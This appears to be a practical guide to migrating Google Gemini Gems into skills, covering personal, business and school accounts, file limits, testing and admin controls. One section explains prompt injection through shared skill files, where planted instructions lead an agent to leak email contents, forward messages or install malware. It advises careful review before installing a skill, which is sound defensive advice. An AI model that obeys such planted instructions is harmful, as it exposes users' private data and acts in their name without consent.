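Some of the failures in Google's test involved requests for an old model. One person wanted help with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was returning its answer in pieces. Every model failed that request even with the skill, which steered them towards the newest products. Similarly, a household skill that specifies metric units may get in the way when somebody asks about an American recipe.

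A skill can also be too long. *8 Tips for Writing Agent Skills*, on Schmid's website, warns that long, comprehensive instructions with too much context make results worse. It recommends direct commands, an example near the start and a reason for any rule that matters, so that the model can apply the rule to cases the author did not foresee. Skills written by Gemini may be too detailed, as Pathak's contained more detail than the request. Removing instructions for things Gemini would do anyway is likely to improve the draft.

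Skills also go out of date. Schmid and McDonald point out that users had to update the coding skill by hand, so an old copy could stay on someone's computer and eventually do more harm than good, even though the skill was meant to replace outdated knowledge. Each of Google Cloud's public skills for developers has an owner who revises it when a product changes or when repeated tests show a drop in quality. A private user can get some of the same benefit by keeping prices, dates and names in a live Drive file and leaving only the lasting rules in the skill.

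### Installing other people's skills

Installing a stranger's skill means letting that person give Gemini instructions. Most will be harmless, and many will be better than what the user would have written. But the author may have included an instruction that the user would never have agreed to, which is easy to hide in a long file.

Google's help page on Spark warns about prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material an AI system will read. It lists websites, emails, documents and .md files as possible carriers, and SKILL.md is an .md file. An attacker might tell the agent to collect private details from the user's email and post them publicly, forward messages to an outside service, or run a command that installs malicious software. The warning covers everything the agent reads, but it is especially relevant to skills because Gemini is meant to follow a skill's instructions,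 while it should treat instructions in a web page with suspicion.

The damage a bad skill can do depends on what Gemini can access. In a chat with no apps connected, the likely result is a bad or biased answer. In a task where Gemini can read Gmail, browse websites where the user is signed in and run code on a remote computer, the same skill could leak information or act in the user's name. Gemini is designed to ask for confirmation before it sends messages, changes data or buys things, but Google says its safeguards do not remove every risk. It also says a user who is offline may be unable to stop a scheduled task from doing something unintended.

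The review step before installation is the best opportunity to catch a problem. The user should read all the instructions and open every attached file, checking for any instruction to send, upload, download or run something the job does not require. A newsletter skill, for example, should not need to search for bank statements. The user should also check the description, because a very broad one could lead Gemini to use the skill in unrelated chats. If the package contains scripts and the user cannot read code, it is better not to install it unless it comes from someone they trust.

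Even a careful review covers only the version the user saw. The author might later change a live Drive file, or someone with Edit permission might change the instructions. With a text-only skill, the user can easily avoid this by copying the instructions into a new skill of their own, without the original attachments. They can try it first in an ordinary chat with invented details.

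## Moving Gems on a personal account

Gems on adults' personal accounts became read-only on 17 November 2026, and Google plans to remove them on 17 December. Until then, owners can open a Gem, read its instructions and download its files, so 16 December is the last safe day. *Geminiの「Gem」が11/17に読み取り専用に* (ai-lab, 2026), a user's guide on the Japanese site Tips, gives the fullest account of the terms, drawing on Google's help pages as of 25 October. For users under 18, Google has promised only a later date. They may have longer, but they can copy their instructions by the 16th to be safe.

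Google has changed its wording on whether a read-only Gem still answers questions. The September banner that Li reported said people could use their Gems until they migrated. A month later, according to ai-lab, the help page said that after 17 November people could open a Gem but not use it, edit it or make a new one. The later wording is more specific, so it is probably right. Trying to send a message in a read-only Gem will settle the question.

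### What Google converts, and when

Google makes a draft skill from each Gem. According to Siddiqui, the draft keeps the Gem's description, instructions, sharing permissions and any knowledge files that skills accept. Google has not explained how it will adapt the text. A skill's name can't contain spaces, so a Gem called "Spanish tutor" presumably becomes something like "spanish-tutor".

It is less clear when the drafts appear. Google's banner said it would begin migrating Gems on 17 November, but according to ai-lab, Google recreates each Gem as a skill when it removes the Gem. Some people may therefore find drafts on their Skills page now, while others may see none until 17 December, when they can no longer open the original to compare. Anyone who relies on a Gem every week should make the skill by hand now, which takes a few minutes if there are no files.

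To use skills, a user must be 18 or over, be signed in, and have Keep Activity, the setting that saves their Gemini activity, switched on. Someone who leaves it off for privacy can't use skills, but they can keep their Gem's instructions in a document and paste them into a chat when needed.

### List the Gems and save what is in them

Moving a Gem is easiest on a computer, because users can add files to skills only on the web and in the Mac app. Gems are in the left-hand menu at gemini.google.com, sometimes under More. The button that opens a Gem's details may be labeled Edit or View.

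ai-lab suggests writing the Gems into a table, with columns for when the owner uses each one, what files it has, what to do with it and by what date. In the guide's invented example, a Gem for quotation emails has no files and only needs remaking. Another tidies meeting notes and has two PDFs to check after the move, and a third has a .zip file to download first. The guide recommends starting with Gems that the owner uses often and can remake quickly. It is fine to mark a forgotten Gem "don't remake".

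The list may not include every Gem that other people have shared, because Google adds a shared Gem only after the recipient has opened and interacted with it. Anyone who can't find a shared Gem there can look for the original link.

For each Gem worth keeping, the owner should copy the name, description and full instructions into a document, list the Gem's files there, and then download them. Files attached from Google Drive remain in Drive, so listing their names is enough.

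Files uploaded from a computer may be out of date, because users had to upload them again after any change (Google, 2024). If someone uploaded a price list as a PDF two years ago, they may have a newer version on their laptop, and the new skill should have that one.

### Files and tools that do not carry over

A skill can hold 100 MB of files in total. Gems allowed more. In 2024, Google let users upload ten files at a time, each up to 100 MB, or up to 1,000 MB per batch. If a Gem exceeds the new limit, Google drops the largest files first, according to ai-lab and *Gems-Aus* (Schock, 2026), an AI-assisted German article that also cites Google's help page.

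Google also leaves out audio, video, archives, old Microsoft Office formats and files from GitHub, whatever their size. The newer Office formats (.docx, .xlsx and .pptx) are not on the list of exclusions.

Skills do not yet work with Canvas (an editing space beside the chat), Deep Research (which reads many websites and writes a report), Guided Learning (which teaches a subject step by step), or video and music generation. These tools all remain in the Gemini app, so the usual workaround is to split the job between a skill and an ordinary chat. The table's limits for ordinary chats come from Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps*.

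| What is lost | What to do instead |
|---|---|
| Old Office files (.doc, .xls, .ppt) | Save them in the newer format, or convert them to Google Docs, Sheets or Slides |
| Archives (.zip, .tar, .7z, .rar, .gz, .tgz) | Extract the contents and attach only the files the skill needs |
| Audio | Attach a transcript, or upload the recording to the chat (10 minutes in total on a free account, 3 hours with Google AI Pro or Ultra) |
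| Video | Attach a transcript and a few still images, or upload the video to the chat (5 minutes in total, or 1 hour with Pro or Ultra) |
| GitHub files | Copy the important code into a text file, or add the repository to an ordinary chat (up to 5,000 files and 100 MB) |
| Files beyond 100 MB | Remove what the skill doesn't need, shrink large PDFs, or split the job between two skills |
| Deep Research | Run it in an ordinary chat, then use the skill on the finished report in a new chat |
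| Canvas | Let the skill write the text, then paste it into a separate chat and edit it in Canvas there |
| Guided Learning | Use it in an ordinary chat with the tutor's rules pasted in, or tell the skill to ask one question at a time and wait for the answer |
| Video and music generation | Let the skill write the prompt, then paste it into an ordinary chat |

Some of these substitutes are poor. A transcript of a Spanish listening exercise leaves out the pronunciation, which was the point of the exercise. The learner would do better to keep the recordings in a folder and upload one at the start of each lesson.

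### An example with 136 MB of files

Suppose a volunteer at a village museum has a Gem that answers visitors' questions. Its files are scanned newspapers, a Google Doc of notes on old houses, a burial list in the old Excel format, recorded interviews with older residents and a zipped folder of photographs.

| Files | Size in the Gem | Carries over as it stands | After preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
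| Newspapers (PDF) | 30 MB | 30 MB | 30 MB |
| House notes (Google Doc) | 1 MB | 1 MB | 1 MB |
| Burial list (.xls) | 5 MB | 0 | About 5 MB |
| Interviews (audio) | 60 MB | 0 | Well under 1 MB |
| Photographs (.zip) | 40 MB | 0 | About 40 MB |
| Total | 136 MB | 31 MB | About 76 MB |

If the volunteer does nothing, the draft skill will contain less than a quarter of the material by size. It will still answer questions about the newspapers and the houses, so the loss may go unnoticed until a visitor asks about a grave.

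The volunteer can quickly fix the spreadsheet by opening it in Excel and saving it as .xlsx, or by converting it to a Google Sheet. If it's a Google Sheet, the skill will use later corrections. Unzipping the photographs hardly changes their size, because most photo formats are already compressed. The volunteer may want to combine related pictures into a PDF with captions, since Gemini can't identify the people in a picture from a filename like IMG_2041.

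The interviews need the most work. At a common MP3 quality, 60 MB is a little over an hour of sound. A subscriber could upload the whole recording to an ordinary chat and ask for a transcript. A free account has a ten-minute limit, so the volunteer would have to cut the recording into seven pieces or use other transcription software. An hour of speech is roughly 9,000 words, which makes a very small text file. The volunteer should check surnames and place names against the recording, because transcription software often gets these wrong and the skill would repeat the errors to visitors.

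The rule about dropping the largest files first could cause a worse problem by removing files in supported formats. Suppose the newspapers were a single 70 MB PDF, bringing the total to 176 MB. If Google removes the unsupported files before it measures the rest, 71 MB remains and all the supported files survive. If it measures first, it drops the PDF first because it is the largest file, and only the 1 MB Google Doc survives. The published rule doesn't make the order clear, so owners of any Gem over 100 MB should download the large supported files too.

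### Make the skill, or repair the draft

Google's help page gives three steps for moving a Gem by hand, whose headings appear in the link in HelenTech's *Google、Gemini の「スキル」を無料の個人アカウントにも拡大*: open the Gem and download its files, create a new skill and copy the details over, and, to add files, download the skill and upload it again with them. That was in September. Since mid-November, people have also been able to attach files while creating a skill by hand, so the order is now:

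1. Open Customize in the left-hand menu (under More if it isn't visible), then Skills. Check for a draft with the Gem's name.
2. If there is a draft, compare it with the saved document. If not, create a skill by hand and paste in the name, description and instructions.
3. Rewrite the description so that it names the job and the requests that should set it off.
4. Attach the prepared files. If an existing draft has no button for adding files, download the skill and upload it again with them, or create a new one.
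5. Read the instructions through and remove anything that made sense only in a Gem.

The description usually needs the most attention. "Museum helper" was enough for a Gem that the volunteer chose from a list, but Gemini has to find the skill on its own. A description such as "Answers visitors' questions about the village's people, buildings and history from the museum's records" gives it much more information.

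The instructions may also contain lines that suited the Gem but don't suit a skill. If the Gem began each conversation by welcoming the visitor to the museum, the skill may do the same in the middle of a chat about next month's opening hours. An instruction to run Deep Research, or to consult "the recordings", refers to something the skill doesn't have. Google's help page gives no maximum length for a skill's instructions, as ai-lab notes, so users who paste in a long text may want to save the skill, reopen it and check that the last line is still there.

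If Google creates a draft on 17 December from a Gem the owner has already remade by hand, the account will have two skills with similar descriptions, and Gemini could use the one without the repairs. The owner should check the Skills page again that week and delete the draft once the handmade version has passed its tests.

### Test the old and the new on the same three requests

The fairest test is to give the Gem and the skill the same three requests, which should cover different things the Gem does, and compare the answers. The museum volunteer could ask when the mill closed, which requires a fact from the files. They could also ask for an explanation of a flood for a class of eight-year-olds, to test a rule about short, simple answers for children. The third request could be a question the records can't answer, such as who owned the village's first car, to check that Gemini acknowledges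 the gap.

If the Gem no longer accepts messages, the volunteer can pick three requests with good answers from its old chats, give them to the skill word for word, and compare the answers. An old answer may come from an earlier Gemini model, so small differences don't necessarily mean the conversion went wrong.

Someone with no useful old chats can paste the Gem's instructions into an ordinary chat, attach the same files and ask the three questions there. A Gem was only text and files, so the chat should behave much like it, although Gemini may follow pasted instructions less consistently over a long conversation.

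Each request to the skill should go in a new chat, with the skill called by name, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. The wording will vary even when the skill is working correctly, so the things to check are whether the facts are right and whether the answer follows the rules. If a result looks odd, asking again will show whether it was a one-off.

The volunteer should then repeat the requests without naming the skill, to test whether Gemini finds it. Tutors and other Gems for long conversations also need a longer test. A Gem's instructions applied to the whole chat, so the learner should continue for several messages and check that Gemini still corrects mistakes the way they asked. If it stops, they can call the skill again or paste the rules at the start of the lesson.

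### How failures show

When Gemini doesn't use a skill, the user gets an ordinary answer, which may be longer than usual, in the wrong format or based on general knowledge instead of the attached files. Calling the skill by name narrows down the cause. If the answer is then correct, the skill's description is too vague or uses different words from the request. If the answer is still wrong, the fault is in the instructions or files. If the skill doesn't appear in the menu, the user should check Keep Activity and whether the skill is switched on.

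The opposite failure is Gemini using a skill unasked. For example, the volunteer asks for a birthday message for a neighbour and gets three sentences about the neighbour's house in 1890. Gemini applies skills in the background, according to *Gem廃止正式発表。Gemini「スキル」展開* (石井, 2026), so an odd tone or unexpected format may be the only sign. A narrower description usually helps, such as one ending "use only for questions from museum visitors". If it doesn't, the owner can switch the skill off until they need it.

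A missing file is the hardest problem to spot, because Gemini may give a plausible guess without it. The volunteer can check by asking one question per file about a detail that appears nowhere else, such as the name in the last row of the burial list or the nickname one resident gave the schoolmaster in the interviews. If an answer is wrong or vague, the volunteer knows which file to check. The same questions are useful after any later change to the files.

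### Old chats, shared Gems and Opal

Google's guidance on the transition does not cover what happens to old Gem chats. The link in HelenTech's September article includes the help page's questions, one of which is about finding chats that used a particular skill, but none is about chats with a Gem. The chats may well stay in the user's history, since Google has announced only that it will remove the Gems. Still, it is safer to save anything important, such as a year of Spanish lessons or the notes for a novel. Users can copy important answers into a document now. For larger collections, Google has a help page called "Download your Gemini Apps data". It is best to finish the export and open it to check that the Gem chats are there before 17 December.

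Siddiqui and Schock both say that a shared Gem's permissions carry over. Google has not made clear whether people who already had access to a Gem must install the new skill, as they would any other shared skill. The owner should check the group's access to any Drive files, send everyone the new skill's name and ask one person to try it. People who use someone else's Gem can't repair it, so before the deadline they should ask the owner whether a replacement is coming, or request a copy of the instructions.

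The mini-apps called "Gems from Google Labs" do not convert into skills. According to ai-lab, they and Opal, which runs them, were due to close in November. If a mini-app still opens, its maker should copy the prompt from every step and note what each step passes to the next. A simple sequence, such as summarising an article, then writing five quiz questions about it, can become a numbered list in a single skill. For a longer sequence, the maker can write a skill for each step and have one skill refer to another, as 石井 describes. An app with its own screens and buttons would need a different tool.

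### After 17 December

From 17 December, nobody will be able to open a Gem on an adult's personal account, and Google has not described any way to restore one. Missing the date should do little harm if the Gem has no files, because its instructions should be in the draft skill. But the draft skill will not contain files in unsupported formats, and the Gem may hold the only copy of one, for example if the owner uploaded an interview from an old phone and then deleted the original. Saving those files is more urgent than rewriting any instructions.

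## Moving Gems in businesses and schools

Business accounts keep their Gems until at least 1 March 2027, and education accounts until at least 1 June 2027. Administrators need the extra time mainly to find Gems that something else depends on, such as an automated process or a school assignment. At the deadline, Google will turn any remaining Gems into draft skills, but it will not repair the processes or assignments that used them.

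### The dates and the October delay

McNeal took the timetable below from Google's post of 30 September. According to HelenTech's *Google、「Gem」から「スキル」への移行スケジュールを公表。Workspace は10 月 5 日から展開開始* (2026), Google gave the 2027 dates as the earliest possible, so the actual dates may be later but should not be earlier.

| Date | Accounts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2026 | Business and education | Skills start to reach Workspace apps such as Docs and Gmail |
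| 13 October 2026 | Business and education | Planned start of skills in the Gemini app, which Google then postponed |
| 17 November 2026 | Business and education | Gems move to the Gemini app's Settings panel, where people can still create, edit and use them |
| 1 March 2027 | Business and enterprise | Gems stop working, as do automated flows that use them; remaining Gems become draft skills in the Gemini app |
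| 1 June 2027 | Education | The same, and Gems also disappear from Google Classroom and other learning platforms |

Mehta reported on 14 October that Google had paused the Gemini app rollout, with no new date, to make it "safe and reliable". The rollout has since resumed. In weekly summaries reproduced in Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google announced on 13 November that skills were rolling out in Workspace Studio and the Workspace apps, and a week later described skills in the Gemini app as recently launched. By 17 November, HelenTech could share them from a Workspace account.

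The summaries up to 27 November mention no change to the 2027 dates. Mehta gives 1 March for education accounts too, but this is probably a mistake because McNeal and HelenTech both took the June date from Google's post. Administrators can check for later changes on Google's page for them, *About the transition from Gems to skills*.

Schools that teach into June or July will lose their Gems before the school year ends. In England, for example, GCSE exams continue into June, so students could lose a revision Gem partway through their exams.

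In the meantime, staff who don't know that Gems have moved to Settings may think Google has already deleted them, especially if they have read about the December deadline for personal accounts. A short message telling them where to look would save the help desk some work.

### Finding the Gems that matter

Asking staff to list their own Gems is a good start, but it will miss some important ones.

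Shared Gems are the easiest to trace because Google stores them in Drive, according to its help page *Turn Gem sharing on or off*. A list of these Gems won't show which ones people still use, so someone has to ask the users. Turning off Gem sharing is a poor way to clean up, because people can still open Gems that colleagues have already shared and can share them with others from Drive.

Gems inside automated flows are harder to find. A flow is a sequence of steps built in Workspace Studio, such as "when a complaint arrives, draft a reply and save it". In April 2026, Google added a step called "Ask a Gem", which sends a prompt to a Gem and passes the answer to the next step (Google, 2026). The step was on by default wherever an administrator allowed Gemini steps, according to the copy of the announcement in Devicebase's *Use your Gems in your Google Workspace Studio flows* (2026), so staff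 may have built such flows without the IT department knowing.

Google described the step as working with "private Gems", so a search for shared Gems in Drive may not find them. The simplest method is to ask everyone who uses Studio to open each of their flows and look for the step. They can rule out Gems with files from Google Photos, which never appeared in Studio.

When someone shares a flow by link, the recipient gets a separate copy, according to Google's *Allow people to share flows in Workspace Studio*. If a sales manager shared a flow with nine colleagues, there may be ten copies to fix. It is quicker to repair one, share the new version and ask the colleagues to delete their old copies.

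Some work Gems may be on employees' personal accounts, where an administrator can't see them, so the request to staff should go out well before 17 December.

### Replacing an "Ask a Gem" step

The "Ask Gemini" step, combined with a skill, replaces the "Ask a Gem" step. Google says that a skill made in Workspace Studio works in "Ask Gemini". The flow's owner copies the Gem's instructions into a new Studio skill, attaches the reference files, and rebuilds the flow with the new step.

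Google's automatic conversion won't do this. It puts draft skills in the Gemini app, and McNeal reports that skills do not sync between the Gemini app and Workspace. If a company did nothing, on 2 March it would have a draft skill with the right instructions in the Gemini app, but its flow in Workspace would be broken.

Google offered "Ask a Gem" to all the main Education editions, including the free Education Fundamentals, but Studio skills require a paid add-on, Google AI Pro for Education. A school without the add-on can try pasting the Gem's instructions into the prompt of the "Ask Gemini" step, if its edition includes that step. A business can reasonably do the same when the instructions are short and only one flow uses them.

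### One Gem, two skills

Skills don't sync between the Gemini app and Workspace Studio, so Workspace customers who use the same Gem in the Gemini app and in the side panel of Docs or Gmail must make its replacement twice, once in the app and once in Studio.

The change makes Gemini harder to maintain for these customers. A company that changes its slogan must now edit two skills instead of one Gem. If it updates only the skill in the Gemini app, Gemini will still write the old slogan in Gmail, and staff may take a while to find the cause.

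Keeping the details in a shared Google Doc reduces the risk. Both skills can use the document as a reference file, with only a brief instruction to follow it. The Studio skill should pick up edits to the document as the Gemini app skill does, but this is worth testing by changing one word and running both skills.

Some Gems need only one replacement. A Gem for planning workshops is probably useful only in a long chat, so it can go in the Gemini app. One that shortens emails belongs in the side panel, next to the email. Asking people where they last used a Gem is more useful than asking where they want it, because most will answer the second question with "both".

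### Google Classroom and other learning platforms

Teachers could give pupils a Gem through Google Classroom or other learning platforms that use Gemini LTI. LTI (Learning Tools Interoperability) is a standard that lets a platform open an outside tool inside a course. Google's *Gems in Gemini Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI™) is now rolling out* (2025) names PowerSchool's Schoology and Instructure's Canvas, which is unrelated to the Gemini editing space of the same name.

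The connection to the learning platform needed two administrators, one to turn on the Google services and one to enable Gemini in the platform. The second is probably the best person to ask which courses use Gems, but may work in a different department and may not have heard that Gems are ending. The connection also requires Gem sharing to be on, so a school that switches sharing off early could cut pupils off from a Gem mid-course.

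The best replacement depends on what the Gem did:

- **Homework help.** Since early November teachers have been able to add Guided Learning, Gemini's step-by-step teaching mode, to any Classroom assignment, Releasebot's copies of the summaries show.
- **Questions about set texts.** A teacher can assign a Gemini Notebook containing the class's sources. In October Google added summaries of how students use these notebooks, which gives teachers a view they did not have with Gems. It had also added the notebook tool to Gemini LTI under its old name, NotebookLM, so this option should suit schools on Canvas or Schoology too.
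- **Quizzes and games.** Teachers can build these in Gemini's Canvas and attach them to a Classroom assignment, a feature Google introduced in summer 2026 for students of all ages.

Role-play is harder to replace. Keene's example was a Gem called "Constitutional Convention Delegate", which gave students a character to talk to, a set of sources and a rule for the conversation. She accepted that a skill could produce the same behaviour, but said students would use it among their ordinary chats, with nothing to mark it as a class activity. She also objected that teachers could not post a link to a skill in their learning platform.

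Google has since made skills shareable, which weakens the second objection a little. But each student would still have to install the skill and remember to use it, and several in a class of thirty won't. Keene expects teachers to turn to products built for schools, such as SchoolAI Spaces and Brisk Boost, in which the teacher designs the activity and can see what each student did. A school would first need to check the price and how the company handles students' data.

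Pupils may still be too young to use skills, which also have an age limit on personal accounts. Users designated by their school as under 18 can't use AI features in Workspace Studio, including skills. Teachers planning a lesson around a skill may want to try it from a pupil's account first. In most schools, skills will be more useful to staff, who can use them to write letters home or adapt worksheets.

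### What administrators can control

Most of the settings are in the Google Admin console, where administrators manage their organisation's accounts. The table covers skills made in Workspace Studio and the flows that use them. Blocks made with these settings may not apply to skills in the Gemini app.

| Setting | What it controls | Points to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Create and use skills | Who can make and run Studio skills, by department or group | Turning it off also stops people using the skills they already have |
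| Sharing outside your domain | Whether staff can share Studio skills with outsiders | Can differ between departments |
| Gemini steps | Whether flows can use AI at all | Must be on for "Ask Gemini" to work |
| Individual steps | Which steps people can put in a flow | Blocked steps appear in grey |
| Collaboration steps | Whether flows can email people, post in Chat or edit shared files | New in November, so a flow that used to send emails may need a check |

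The first two settings are under Apps > Google Workspace > Workspace Studio > Skills. Changes can take up to 24 hours to take effect. According to Google, the switch for Gemini steps is under Generative AI, in the Feature access panel for Gemini for Workspace. Google added the control over individual steps in May (*More granular admin controls for Workspace Studio steps and starters*, 2026).

Outside sharing deserves the most thought. Anyone who receives a Studio skill by link gets a copy that includes the owner's text, email addresses and links to Drive files, according to Google's *Allow people to share skills externally*. Recipients need permission to open the files, but they can read all the text. If a sales skill includes the largest discount staff may offer, a supplier with the link can see it. The owner's later corrections presumably won't reach the copy. A cautious organisation could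 turn outside sharing off at first, then allow it for departments that need it, such as a marketing team that works with an agency. Studio's logs record when users change a skill's sharing settings or share it publicly.

### Who should own a shared skill

The skill's owner should be the person responsible for its content. The person who built the Gem was often just the first in the department to try the feature, and may know little about the subject. If the Gem explains the returns policy, for example, the head of customer service should own the skill, because they will hear when the policy changes and can correct the skill that day.

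The owner of a shared Gem can transfer it to a colleague by opening Share, clicking the colleague's role and choosing "Transfer ownership", according to Google's *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps*. Anyone leaving the organization before March should do this while they still have an account. HelenTech's description of sharing skills in the Gemini app mentions View and Edit permissions but not transferring ownership, so it would be unwise to rely on being able to transfer a skill.

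Each important skill should therefore have a second person with Edit permission. The organisation should also keep its full instructions in a document in a shared drive, which belongs to the organisation. If the skill disappears with someone's account, a colleague can rebuild it from the document in a few minutes.

### Sixty Gems in twelve weeks

Suppose a furniture retailer starts on Monday 7 December 2026 and finds 60 Gems. Staff no longer use 24 of them, which leaves 36 to keep. They need 12 of those in both the Gemini app and Workspace, and the other 24 only in the Gemini app. The retailer has to make 24 skills once and 12 skills twice, or 48 in total. 1 March is twelve weeks away, so it needs to make four a week.

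Eight of the 12 Gems needed in both places are part of flows. These should be moved first, because the flows will stop on 1 March and a customer may not get a reply as a result. A Gem that people use only in chats will at least leave a draft skill.

| Dates | What to make | Skills | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–20 December | Studio skills for the Gems in flows | 8 | 8 |
| 21–27 December | Studio skills for the side panels | 4 | 12 |
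| 28 December–17 January | Gemini app versions of the same 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 18 January–28 February | The remaining Gems, starting with those that most people use | 24 | 48 |

This plan assumes that people work through Christmas. If the office closes for two weeks, the retailer has ten weeks left and must make about five skills a week. It still has some slack, because only the 12 Studio skills have no automatic substitute. If it falls behind in January, it can let Google convert some of the other 36 and repair the drafts in March, provided it has saved any files that skills don't accept. A school with the same 60 Gems would have 25 weeks and could manage by making two skills a week.

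The 24 unused Gems need checking before anyone deletes them, because a Gem for the annual report or the January sale will seem abandoned in early December. Its owner can save the instructions in a document and decide later. Gems that nobody wants should be deleted before 1 March, or Google will turn them into drafts that clutter people's Skills pages. Gems that staff have already replaced should also be deleted by then, once the new skill has passed its tests and no flow depends on the old Gem.

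### Checking that a flow works

One of the retailer's flows starts when a complaint arrives in Gmail. It sends the email to a Gem that contains the returns policy, then saves a draft reply for staff to check.

It is safer for the owner to build a new flow beside the old one than to change the original. Google no longer lets people create "Ask a Gem" steps, so an owner who deletes one may be unable to restore it if the replacement turns out to be faulty.

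The new flow should first run on a few old complaints that had good replies, with the results going only to the owner. The owner should check that each answer follows the policy and that the next step can use it. For instance, the Gem may have returned only the text of the reply, while Gemini now adds "Here is a draft you could send". A person in a chat would ignore that line, but the flow will paste it into the email.

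If the answers are polite but don't reflect the returns policy, the step may not be using the skill. The administrator can check Studio's logs, which record when people run skills. If the answers are right but nothing arrives, the cause is more likely to be a blocked step. A flow also can't post in Google Chat if the organisation has turned Chat off, according to Google's *Allow or block Workspace service–specific steps*.

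Both flows can then run side by side for a week, or for one full cycle if the job is monthly, as long as only one of them sends anything to customers. The owner then turns off the old one. Flows that pause need to be switched over earlier, because Studio's new "Wait until" step can hold a flow for up to 14 days. A flow that starts on 20 February, waits ten days and then uses a Gem would reach that step on 2 March and fail.

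In mid-February, the administrator can look for overlooked flows by blocking the "Ask a Gem" step for one department at a time. Google says that a blocked step turns grey in Studio, but not whether existing flows stop running, so it is best to try this on a test flow first. If they do stop, anyone with a forgotten flow will soon complain, and the administrator can turn the step back on while the flow is repaired.
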